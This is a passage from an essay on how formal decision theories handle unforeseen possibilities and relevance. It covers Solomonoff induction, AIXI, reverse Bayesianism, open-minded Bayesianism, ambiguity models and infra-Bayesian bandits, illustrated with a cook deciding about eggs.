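Language models also make some of the mistakes that logicians learned to avoid. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to track the effects of actions one step at a time, and finds that the errors resemble the classic frame, ramification and qualification problems. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as what happens to the spoon when the cup moves. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to work. Unlike Reiter's axioms, a language model may lose track of a listed property, but it can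 also respond to a spoon that nobody listed.

Fodor and Dreyfus both died in 2017, so neither could respond to this evidence. Generalising from rules to all computation now looks like the weakest part of their case.

### Theories and data

More recent critics address language models directly. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that these models predict from past data, while people form theories that go beyond the data and guide their search for new data. "Things are not labeled evidence in nature", as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it.

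Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. Several eminent scientists agreed. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. Felin and Holweg say that no rational Bayesian should have believed in human flight on this evidence. The Wright brothers did believe in it, and they worked out what to measure by dividing the problem into lift, propulsion and steering.

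Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. Its answer to a question about Galileo would place the Earth at the centre of the universe, because nearly all its training texts did. It would be more likely to produce text supporting Tycho Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy, because it could not check either against observations of the sky.

The flight example is weaker evidence for human judgement than it first appears. LeConte had a theory and still picked the wrong fact about birds. Lord Kelvin, who also thought such machines impossible, was an authority on the behaviour of gases and fluids, which Felin and Holweg themselves call extremely relevant to flight. The Wright brothers succeeded after some of the best scientists of the day had judged wrongly, but many other inventors with equally bold beliefs failed. Felin and Holweg admit that they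 chose the case opportunistically.

The 1633 model should worry anyone who assumes that the most frequent claim is the true one. But its main handicap is that it can only read, and an astronomer who never looked through a telescope would have been limited in the same way. Rosco Hunter replies in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* that a well-prompted model can start from an unsupported belief and propose a causal hypothesis, which an experiment could then refine. This answers the claim that models can't go beyond the consensus, but it leaves open whether they can tell which unsupported beliefs are worth testing.

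One part of the case is out of date. Felin and Holweg cite a set of abstract puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet as a test of whether a system can solve problems it has not met before, and say that existing systems rely on memorised answers. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the original version. But Felin and Holweg had already described a higher ability, formulating the right problem, and solving someone else's puzzles is little evidence of it. They also allowed that future systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they consider human.

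The position had softened by 2026. Felin and Holweg had called Felipe Csaszar's earlier claims for AI "vastly overstated", but Csaszar wrote *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) with a group that included Todd Zenger, who had developed the theory-based view of business with Felin. They divide strategic reasoning into four levels, from forecasting a trend to building a new causal model of a situation no one has seen. They leave the framing of the problem to people at every level, and at the first they add that judgements of relevance rest with people "at least for now". They regard it as an empirical question whether machines will advance by learning to reason about causes or by some other route. This position differs from the claim that no formal procedure could ever decide what is relevant, and it is easier to defend.

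### Creatures for whom things matter

The strongest current defence of the view that no formal procedure can decide what is relevant comes from biology. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every organism, even the simplest bacterium, picks out what is relevant to it, and that no algorithm can fully capture how it does so. Water is like thick syrup to a paramecium but a thin fluid to a porpoise, so even what water is like depends on the organism dealing with it.

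Proponents of this view argue that relevant things have no property in common, so nobody can define the class of them or list its members in advance. They also argue that a program searching for what is relevant needs limits on its search, and that finding good limits is another search, which needs limits of its own. Rules of thumb don't help, they say, because one must recognise what kind of situation one is in before choosing a rule. Jaeger and colleagues compare this conclusion to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich consistent system of mathematics contains truths it can't prove.

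These arguments show that nobody can write a complete theory of relevance ahead of time, but not that a program can't respond to things its programmers never listed. Finite programs constantly handle new English sentences, even though no one can list them all. The regress would also affect organisms unless something stopped it. If evolution could stop it for bacteria, it isn't obvious why training couldn't do something similar for a machine. The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy, and his theorem gives no reason to think that living things escape the limits of formal systems.

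Jaeger and colleagues also say that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't encode "explicitly or implicitly". The claim is hard to test, because one could say that any problem a machine solves was implicitly encoded in its rules. They accept that a program may mimic the process from outside, so their argument is mostly about whether a machine works in the same way as a living thing, and less about whether it can reach equally good decisions.

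Finally, they argue that an organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it and therefore relevant, while an algorithm has only the goals that people give it. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself and not only to one's representation of it. On this view, a cook with judgement not only updates an entry about a guest's allergies but also holds herself responsible for what happens to the guest.

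A fact is relevant only in relation to some goal, but it doesn't matter who supplied the goal. If a program's task is to serve dinner without harming anyone, an allergy is relevant even if the program has no stake in the outcome. However, people rarely state their goals in full. The cook's utilities covered omelets, wasted eggs and washing-up, but not her guests' safety. She put the egd down anyway because she cared about their safety. A machine in her place would have to get that preference from a written statement or from training on what people say and do, and a complete statement of what people care about is no easier to write than a complete list of states.

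## The view that one universal model could cover every world

One way to avoid leaving out the truth is to include every hypothesis a computer could work out. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting observations by considering all the programs that could have produced them. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that this completes Bayesian statistics, which provides a rule for revising beliefs but not for choosing the initial hypotheses. The usual advice is to choose a small class that contains the truth, but the cook's three rates of rotten eggs did not include the true one. Solomonoff's class is the same for every problem and contains every world a computer could simulate.

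### A weighted vote of programs

Solomonoff's method treats all observations as a string of bits. For the eggs, we can write 0 for a good one and 1 for a rotten one. The programs are also strings of bits, and they run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

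$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine, and U(p) = x* means that program p prints x, possibly followed by more bits. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next bit, one discards every program whose output contradicts an observation and takes a weighted vote of the rest. The probability that the next egg is rotten is M(x1)/M(x).

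Suppose the first ten eggs are good, recorded as 0s. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a program that prints 0 forever with one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. Both fit the eggs so far. If the first program is 20 bits long and the second is 35, the first has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as much weight, so together they make a good eleventh egg far more probable than a bad one.

The second program still keeps its small weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces this to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence. If a watch shows one o'clock, it might be right, or it might be two hours slow and the time is really three. Solomonoff's method keeps both explanations but gives more weight to the simpler one. Programs can also use random bits, so the class includes worlds that involve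 chance, such as a farm where each egg has a 12% chance of being rotten.

### How many mistakes it can make

In a world without chance, each time the weighted majority is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight are eliminated. The true program is never eliminated. If it is 1,000 bits long, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the majority can be wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

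When the source involves chance, even someone who knew it perfectly would sometimes guess wrong. The guarantee therefore compares probabilities. Let μ be the true source, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Since that program is in the mixture, M gives every string at least 2 to the power of −K(μ) times its true probability. The expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and M's can therefore never exceed K(μ) ln 2. This quantity is a sum with one term for each bit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Dividing by two gives

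$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where M_t and μ_t are the probabilities of a 1 at step t. (Some programs stop printing, so the votes for 0 and 1 may not add up to 1 until one rescales them. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the bound for the rescaled version.) If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347 over an endless sequence. Predictions could be off by ten percentage points about 34,700 times on average, but not forever.

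This is a remarkable result for a method that assumes only that some program could generate the data. The method has some value even if that assumption is false. *Embedded World-Models*, a MIRI chapter by Demski and Garrabrant, points out that the method's predictions can be only a limited amount worse than those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like.

The total number of errors is guaranteed to be finite, but the guarantee doesn't cover when they will occur. It is little help if one of them is about whether an omelet will put a guest in hospital. Hutter also acknowledges that the method assigns some probabilities oddly. After a million sunrises, it gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a typical day nearby, because a short program can single out that date.

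### New theories without new hypotheses

Hutter also claims that Solomonoff's class never needs enlarging, "at least theoretically", because it includes hypotheses that nobody has yet named. This bears directly on unforeseen events. For example, astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. An ordinary Bayesian has to add general relativity to the list of hypotheses, and it is unclear what prior to give it when the evidence is already in. In Solomonoff's class, the theory was there from the start, with a weight set by its length. A theory built around the known facts gains no advantage, since a program that has to contain those facts is long.

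This directly answers Binmore's point about Newton and the photon. Solomonoff's programs already included one that computes the predictions of quantum theory, even in Newton's day. His method can also handle the egg that hovers halfway down the glass, as long as the observation can be written in bits, because the programs had already assigned it a probability.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 Hutter extended it to choice with AIXI, an ideal agent that acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as the policy π that maximises

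$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu(\pi)$$

where the sum runs over all computable worlds ν, and V_ν(π) is the reward that the policy can expect in that world, on a scale from 0 to 1, with distant rewards counting for less. This is an expected utility calculation in which the states are programs. It also amounts to the plan for an entire life that Savage called ridiculous. Savage thought the largest possible world was hopelessly vague, but the set of all programs is perfectly definite.

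AIXI already allows for any event that a computer could simulate, because some program's output includes it. If the cook were AIXI, some of her programs would include a guest with an allergy. When someone mentioned the allergy, the programs that had predicted that remark would gain influence at the expense of the others. She would not need a new act to cook rice, because cooking rice is a new sequence of movements she can already make.

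However, AIXI's rewards are set from outside. If the reward signal left out the guests' safety, as the cook's table did, AIXI would predict the guest's illness accurately, but the illness wouldn't affect its choice of action. A universal class supplies the states missing from the table, but someone still has to specify which outcomes the reward should reflect.

### No computer can run it

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be about to start or may never print anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which. Solomonoff's defenders reply that one can approximate M by running more programs for longer, and that an ideal can serve as a "gold standard" even if nobody can reach it. Neth notes that more computing can temporarily make a prediction worse, because a prediction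 is a ratio of two estimates, even though the estimates themselves only rise towards their true values.

A deeper problem, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, is that every computable approximation leaves out some computable worlds. Suppose the cook runs a program that predicts whether each egg will be rotten, and her supplier has a copy. Before packing each egg, he runs the program. He packs a rotten egg if the program gives that outcome a probability below 50%, and a good one otherwise. The program therefore never gives the egg that arrives a probability above 50%, however long this continues. If it had given the whole sequence a positive probability at the start, its predictions would eventually have become confident and correct. It must therefore have given the sequence a probability of zero, even though the supplier produces it by a simple computable rule.

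Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because no one, including the supplier, can run it. An ordinary egg farm is unlikely to go to this trouble, though a competitor might. More importantly, any system that someone can build covers only a restricted class of worlds, so we still have to ask which worlds it leaves out.

### Which machine measures simplicity

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One could design a machine on which "ten 0s and then 1s" takes one instruction and "0 forever" takes many. After ten good eggs, a model based on that machine would assign a higher probability to the next egg being rotten than to it being good. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, there is some machine on which its shortest program is one bit long.

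The standard reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator, a fixed program placed in front of the original program. If the translator is 300 bits long, changing machines raises the bound on total squared error by at most 104. With enough data, predictions based on different machines almost surely converge.

Neth mainly argues that this reply conflicts with the previous one. Convergence requires the two predictors to agree on which events have probability zero. Solomonoff's priors do, but two computable approximations may not, since each has its own blind spots. They may disagree forever, and can even move towards total disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Allowing only approximations with the same blind spots would rule out some computable worlds in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. A defender might say that approximations are only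 tools for estimating one's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have such probabilities, and it seems to be up to the defender to explain how.

Rathmanner and Hutter think we can exclude perverse machines by requiring a short translator to an agreed reference machine. They admit that people haven't agreed on a reference machine, and that looking for the most natural one is circular. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called finding a formal definition of natural machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

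Starting without any knowledge is also a practical handicap. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, because systems that start with knowledge of Earth do better here. Hutter's answer is to put all existing scientific knowledge before the new data. The ten eggs then come at the end of a very long string, and the choice of machine matters much less. This is a good answer for prediction, but it doesn't solve the problem for AIXI.

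### An agent that never tries anything else

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can harm AIXI permanently. For any computable policy, such as making omelets every night, they construct a "dogmatic prior". This prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation.

Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and an ordinary mixture of worlds has the other 1%. Making anything but an omelet is then worth at most 0.01, so the cook makes omelets as long as she expects more than that from them. No evidence can change her mind, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions about a cook who only makes omelets. Even reading every published scientific paper would not teach her that rice is safe. If someone tells her about the allergy, she will correctly predict that the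 omelet will make the guest ill, and she may still serve it.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the universal Turing machine used to define it. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. For any policy and any rival, there is a world where the policy earns more reward, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

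One remedy is to make the agent explore. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each one currently is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Demski and Garrabrant report that a version of AIXI modified in this way approaches optimal behaviour in any computable world. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent that has to take actions it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward. They also note that an agent can meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, where nothing it does matters any more.

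The dogmatic prior is artificial, and nobody has shown that a sensible machine would produce one, but it does show that an agent's choice of prior matters even with a universal class. To behave sensibly in an unfamiliar world, an agent needs some prior sense of which experiments are safe, and the theory doesn't supply it.

### What the ideal explains

Solomonoff's theory is still useful for showing that considering many possibilities adds little error, while leaving out the truth can add much more. For any countable class that contains the truth, the total squared error is at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth. If the cook considered 100 possible rates of rotten eggs instead of three, including the true rate of 12%, and gave each equal weight, her total error would be at most ½ ln 100, or about 2.3. With her original three rates, she ends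 up almost certain of 20%. That adds 0.0064 to her total error for each egg, or another 2.3 every 360 eggs, without end.

The theory also separates expressing a hypothesis from finding it. A general programming language is enough to express hypotheses, so being unable to list every possibility in advance does not by itself rule out formal models. The difficulty lies in finding the right hypothesis. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a search that runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time according to its weight. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) calls it an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff's method, but a search running at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to reach the first step of a 100-bit program.

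AIXI therefore deals with the relevance problem by considering everything. Dennett's third robot was still trying to do this when the bomb went off. People can't work this way. General relativity was already in Solomonoff's class of hypotheses when astronomers first noticed the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody thought of it for more than half a century.

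## The view that formal theory can be extended to the unforeseen

Solomonoff's method starts with every hypothesis and so never has to add one, whereas people start with a few and add more as they go. Several economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how a formal theory could add hypotheses in this way. Some only add a column to Savage's table, while others give up single probabilities or any assumption about what the world is like.

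### A column for everything else

The simplest extension is to add a catch-all state, "something else", that covers whatever the cook has not thought of. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) traces the idea back at least to a discussion published in 1962, in which Savage took part.

If the cook gives the catch-all a probability of 10%, she might base this figure on experience. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which people judge the chance of a surprise by how often they have been surprised before because of their limited awareness. If something unexpected spoiled two of the cook's last twenty dinners, 10% is a reasonable guess.

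She also needs to know how good each act would be if "something else" happened. Let b, s, t and r stand for those unknown utilities, and let rice be worth 4 in the two familiar states.

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 4.32 + 0.1b |
| Break into a saucer | 4.77 + 0.1s |
| Throw away | 4.36 + 0.1t |
| Cook rice | 3.6 + 0.1r |

If the four unknown numbers are equal, the saucer is still best and the catch-all makes no difference. Rice is best only if r exceeds s by more than 11.7. If the surprise is an allergy to eggs, r exceeds s by 104, but "something else" also covers the case in which the rice makes the guest ill. The cook can't say which acts would turn out badly without saying what the surprise is, and then it would no longer belong in the catch-all.

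Drechsler distinguishes state space uncertainty, where the list of states is incomplete, from option uncertainty, where a person can't say what an act would lead to in a given state. Adding a catch-all state completes the list but creates option uncertainty, which is not obviously an improvement. In Drechsler's model, people who dislike option uncertainty stick with the status quo if they believe it is free of that uncertainty.

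Karni and Vierø (2014) try to fill in the missing utility by inferring it from a person's choices. This assigns a value to outcomes that she can't imagine and that may not exist. For example, if a cook refuses to prepare an unfamiliar fish even though every result she can name would be fine, she presumably puts a low value on surprises. That could justify general caution, but it wouldn't tell her that the danger lay in the eggs. A cook who took the 10% seriously might at least ask her guests if there was anything she should know. Asking would be an excellent idea, but she couldn't use the table to work out what it is worth.

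Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all is well defined. They argue that to understand "none of the above", a person needs some grasp of the full range of possibilities, which she lacks. They concede that this argument may prove too much, since people hold beliefs about many things they can't spell out. De Canson goes further and denies that catch-alls are defective at all. The cook does seem to understand that something else might go wrong, even though she can't use that possibility in a calculation.

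### Keeping the old odds

Karni and Vierø's best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, needs no column in reserve. It tells a person how to revise her probabilities once a new possibility has occurred to her. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that she already had in mind, P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one, then

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the cook hears about the allergy and adds a column for it with a probability of 0.10. Under the rule, the other two columns keep their odds of four to one, so their probabilities fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.72 and 0.18. The saucer is now worth 0.9 × 5.3 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.23, and rice is worth 4. If she later learns that nobody is allergic, updating by Bayes' rule removes the new column and restores the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2.

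The result is sensible, but the rule contributed very little to it, because the cook supplied both the 0.10 and the −100. If she had given the allergy a probability of 0.001, she would still have followed the rule, and she would have served the omelet.

Keeping the old odds makes sense because hearing about an allergy tells the cook nothing about the egg. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that a new idea often bears on the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who had said she was working late, enter his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This possibility had not occurred to him, and it makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship.

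A defender can reply that the man should apply the rule to more complete descriptions. Suppose he starts with 90% for an affair and 10% for a friendship with no party. When he thinks of the party, he gives 60% to a friendship with a party, and the first two fall to 36% and 4%. Their odds are still nine to one, even though the total for friendship has risen from 10% to 64%. Karni and Vierø's own states are complete descriptions of this kind, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible for them. But they object to defending the general rule this way, because "they are just friends" looks like the same claim before and after the man thinks of the party.

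Their other kind of example divides the existing columns more finely instead of adding a new one. Someone wondering whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. She thinks the owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers, and she becomes more confident of a thriller. Similarly, the cook might realise that eggs spoil faster in the sun, and then remember that the sixth egg spent a week on the windowsill. If her probability that the egg is good falls to 40%, she should throw it away, whereas she would have broken it into the saucer if she had kept the odds at four to one.

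One could argue that the cook already had all the evidence and was only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the link that the new idea supplied. One could also split the event into two steps, first adding the idea with the odds unchanged and then learning something from it. They see no reason for the second step, since no new information arrives between the two. Their answers seem right as a description of how people think, because people usually see what follows from an idea at the moment they have it.

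Karni himself has since loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a new outcome to eliminate some of the old states.

### Two discoveries with the same arithmetic

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) presents a pair of cases that cause more trouble. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, who could be the singer. If you give this possibility 20%, the landlord and Bob drop to 40% each, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%, which seems reasonable.

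Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 50% and the lion 50%. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 20% and keep heads and the lion equally likely, they drop to 40% each, which gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails. The right answer is to keep heads at 50% and give the lion 30% and Stonehenge 20%.

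The starting probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can get both right. Mahtani criticises a general version of reverse Bayesianism that the philosopher Richard Bradley defends, but a narrower version raises a similar question. Before applying it, you have to decide whether the discovery adds a new state or divides an old one, which requires some knowledge of coins and flats.

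Mahtani argues that you had attitudes to the new possibility before it entered your mind. Suppose you learn for certain that there is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if you have stayed in this cosy flat many times and nobody has ever mentioned a third person. In both cases the possibility had never occurred to you, so a model that lists only what you had in mind can't explain the difference.

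This explanation fits the cook well. She had never considered an allergic guest that evening, but she knew roughly how common allergies are and could have used that to choose a sensible figure for the new column. She therefore already had the information needed to revise the table, though the table didn't contain it. Mahtani leaves open whether the explanation extends to radically new concepts. It may not, since Fermi's contemporaries, for example, could hardly have had a hidden opinion about chain reactions before anyone had thought of them.

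Roussos (2024) concludes in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that the theory needs two stages. The first describes how a person's list of possibilities changes, and the second gives a rule for extending her probabilities to the new list. This would distinguish the coin case from the flat case, but most of the difficulty would be in the first stage, where someone has to understand what the new possibility is.

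### New theories and old evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, combine a catch-all with a rule for keeping the old odds, and call the result open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She believes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. It then occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would always give a positive result.

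Suppose she started with even odds on the kitchen. Five positive tests have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen takes precautions, and of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if it does not. Bayes' rule therefore made her practically certain that the kitchen was careless. If contaminated strips had been on her list from the start with a prior of 1%, leaving 99% for the other two hypotheses, the five results would have raised them to

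$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.00016} \approx 98\%$$

where 0.00016 is the average probability of the results under the two old hypotheses.

Open-minded Bayesianism lets her reach this answer even if she thinks of contaminated strips only after seeing the evidence. In the "vocal" version, she reserves some prior probability for a catch-all. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes the 1% for that hypothesis from the catch-all and applies the old evidence to it. The rest of the catch-all stays in the calculation as two symbols, one for its prior and one for how well it predicts the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide say it is unclear how to understand these symbols. In the "silent" version, she ignores the catch-all, picks a probability for contaminated strips directly, and scales down the probabilities of the other two hypotheses while keeping the ratio between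 them.

A standard Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth will almost surely converge on it. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the flexibility to add hypotheses removes that guarantee in all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions, even after the true hypothesis has been added to the list. Convergence can fail because new false theories, made to fit the past data, could keep being added without end.

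Suppose that 12% of a farm's eggs are rotten, and that 6 of the first 50 were. The true hypothesis gives that exact sequence of good and rotten eggs a probability of about one in 90 million. A neighbour proposes that those six eggs were bound to be rotten and that the next one is too. This theory gives the sequence a probability of 1. Even if its prior were only a millionth as large as the true hypothesis's, it would end up about 90 times as probable as the true hypothesis. The next egg will probably refute it, but the neighbour can then propose another theory. Solomonoff's method reduces this problem by giving long programs little weight.

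Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so only future evidence can count in its favour. This restores convergence, but the five positive tests then no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. The inspector would have to check for contamination, perhaps by dipping a strip in clean water, which a careful inspector would do anyway. The remedy looks worse in science, where it would give general relativity no credit for explaining the irregularity in Mercury's orbit.

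Sterkenburg and de Heide say explicitly that neither they nor Wenmackers and Romeijn address how anyone conceives a new hypothesis or when to start considering one. A program could help decide when to start, since it could easily detect that both of the inspector's hypotheses made her results very improbable. But in the story she simply thinks of the strips, and a formal account of open-world judgement most needs to explain that step.

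### Two numbers instead of one

Binmore drops the assumption that every event has a single probability. After a surprise, he says, a person has only the probabilities in her old model to go on. She should treat the old events as measurable and the new ones as unmeasurable. A new event's lower probability is the probability of the largest old event inside it, and its upper probability is that of the smallest old event that contains it.

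He illustrates this with a smaller version of Ellsberg's urn, which holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown mix. The measurable events are "red", with probability 1/3, and "not red", with probability 2/3. No measurable event except the impossible one fits inside "white", so the lower probability of "white" is 0. The smallest measurable event that contains "white" is "not red", so its upper probability is 2/3.

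To value a bet on white, Binmore averages the two numbers, 0 and 2/3. Equal weights give 1/3, which makes white exactly as good a bet as red. Most people in experiments prefer red, and giving the lower number more weight reproduces this preference. With 70% of the weight on 0, for example, the value of white falls to 0.2. But in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore argues that unequal weights would be irrational for this kind of average. He later preferred a geometric mean, which raises each number to a power and multiplies the results. This builds in a dislike of unknown odds, but apparently too much of one. Because the lower number is 0, the product is also 0, so a bet on white would be worthless even though two thirds of the balls may be white.

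A more practical difficulty is that the method gives the cook the same probability for very different unforeseen events. Her old table contains only "good egg" and "rotten egg", and a guest can be allergic in either case. The lower probability of an allergy is therefore 0, its upper probability is 1, and the equal average is 1/2. At that probability she will certainly cook rice, but she will also give 1/2 to a gas leak, a power cut and a burglary as soon as she thinks of each one. Binmore intends the method for the immediate aftermath of a shock, when a person has nothing else to guide them. That may describe a physicist confronted with an entirely new phenomenon, but the cook has met people with allergies and can use that experience to judge how likely one is.

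### Preparing for the worst case

A person can keep a set of probability distributions instead of an upper and a lower number for each event. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the economists who later imagined the talk on cydophines, stated axioms for such a person. Anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she calculated each act's lowest expected utility over the set and chose the act with the highest result.

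Suppose the cook thinks that the chance of a good egg is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95.

| Act | If the chance is 0.6 | If the chance is 0.95 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 3.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Break into a saucer | 5.1 | 5.45 | 5.1 |
| Throw away | 4.88 | 4.81 | 4.81 |

She uses the saucer, without having to choose a figure she can't justify. But the method works well only if the range is well chosen. If she allowed any chance from 0 to 1, the worst cases would be 0, 4.5 and 4.8, and she would throw away every egg she wasn't sure of.

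A set of probabilities handles what Drechsler calls ambiguity, which is uncertainty about how likely the listed states are. It doesn't help with a state missing from the list, because none of the probabilities covers it. The cook's decision therefore depends on which disasters she has thought of. Once she considers the allergy and gives it a chance of anywhere up to 10%, the saucer's worst-case expected utility is −5.41, and she switches to rice. Then she remembers that badly stored rice can poison people. If she gives that the same range and the same utility of −100, the worst case for rice is −6.4, and she goes back to the saucer.

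Binmore sees no reason why a person who tries and fails to make her gut feelings consistent should be left with anything as tidy as a set of possible priors.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on worst-case choice. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may specify only some features of the world. For example, it might specify that each egg from a certain farm has at most a 10% chance of being rotten, and nothing about the weather, the hens or the farmer's motives. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the agent values each act by the distribution under which that act does worst.

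This greatly weakens the assumption of realizability, because the agent's hypothesis class needs to contain only a true partial description of the world, not a complete one. The supplier who outwitted every program the cook could run might still never raise the chance of a bad egg above 10%, and she could learn and rely on this limit without being able to model him.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a simple setting for such learning. Computer scientists call a repeated choice among uncertain options a bandit problem, after the slot machine. In the robust version, one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, but she doesn't know which. In each round she picks an option, an adversary picks any probability distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and she sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the best worst-case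 value available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. The agent's regret after T rounds is the amount by which she falls short of that standard:

$$R_T = T\,V^{*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is her reward in round t. If the true hypothesis puts the chance of a good egg between 0.6 and 0.95, then V* is 5.1, and the standard for 100 breakfasts is 510. This stays the same if the eggs turn out to be 95% good, when breaking them all into the bowl would have earned about 570. The guarantee is modest because the agent competes with what the true hypothesis promises, and not with what she could have achieved.

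Kosoy and Pathak prove that a computer can learn efficiently in one special case. The options and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary geometric space, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking an option to its average outcome. They exclude hypotheses whose solutions come too close to merely touching the edge of the ball of outcomes. Their first algorithm plays an option for a batch of many rounds and averages the results. It picks the option with the best worst case, assuming that the adversary will keep to the kinds of results seen so far. When an average falls outside the expected region, the algorithm enlarges the region. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds in each batch, so they are infrequent. The algorithm doesn't learn, or need to learn, about possibilities that the adversary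 doesn't use.

The regret of this algorithm grows roughly as T to the power of 2/3, where T is the number of rounds. A second algorithm moves on as soon as the results look wrong, without waiting for the batch to finish, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving aside constants and logarithms, the first algorithm's regret is about 460 and the second's is about 100. No algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate than the square root. Kosoy and Pathak report that the language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after they gave it their notes.

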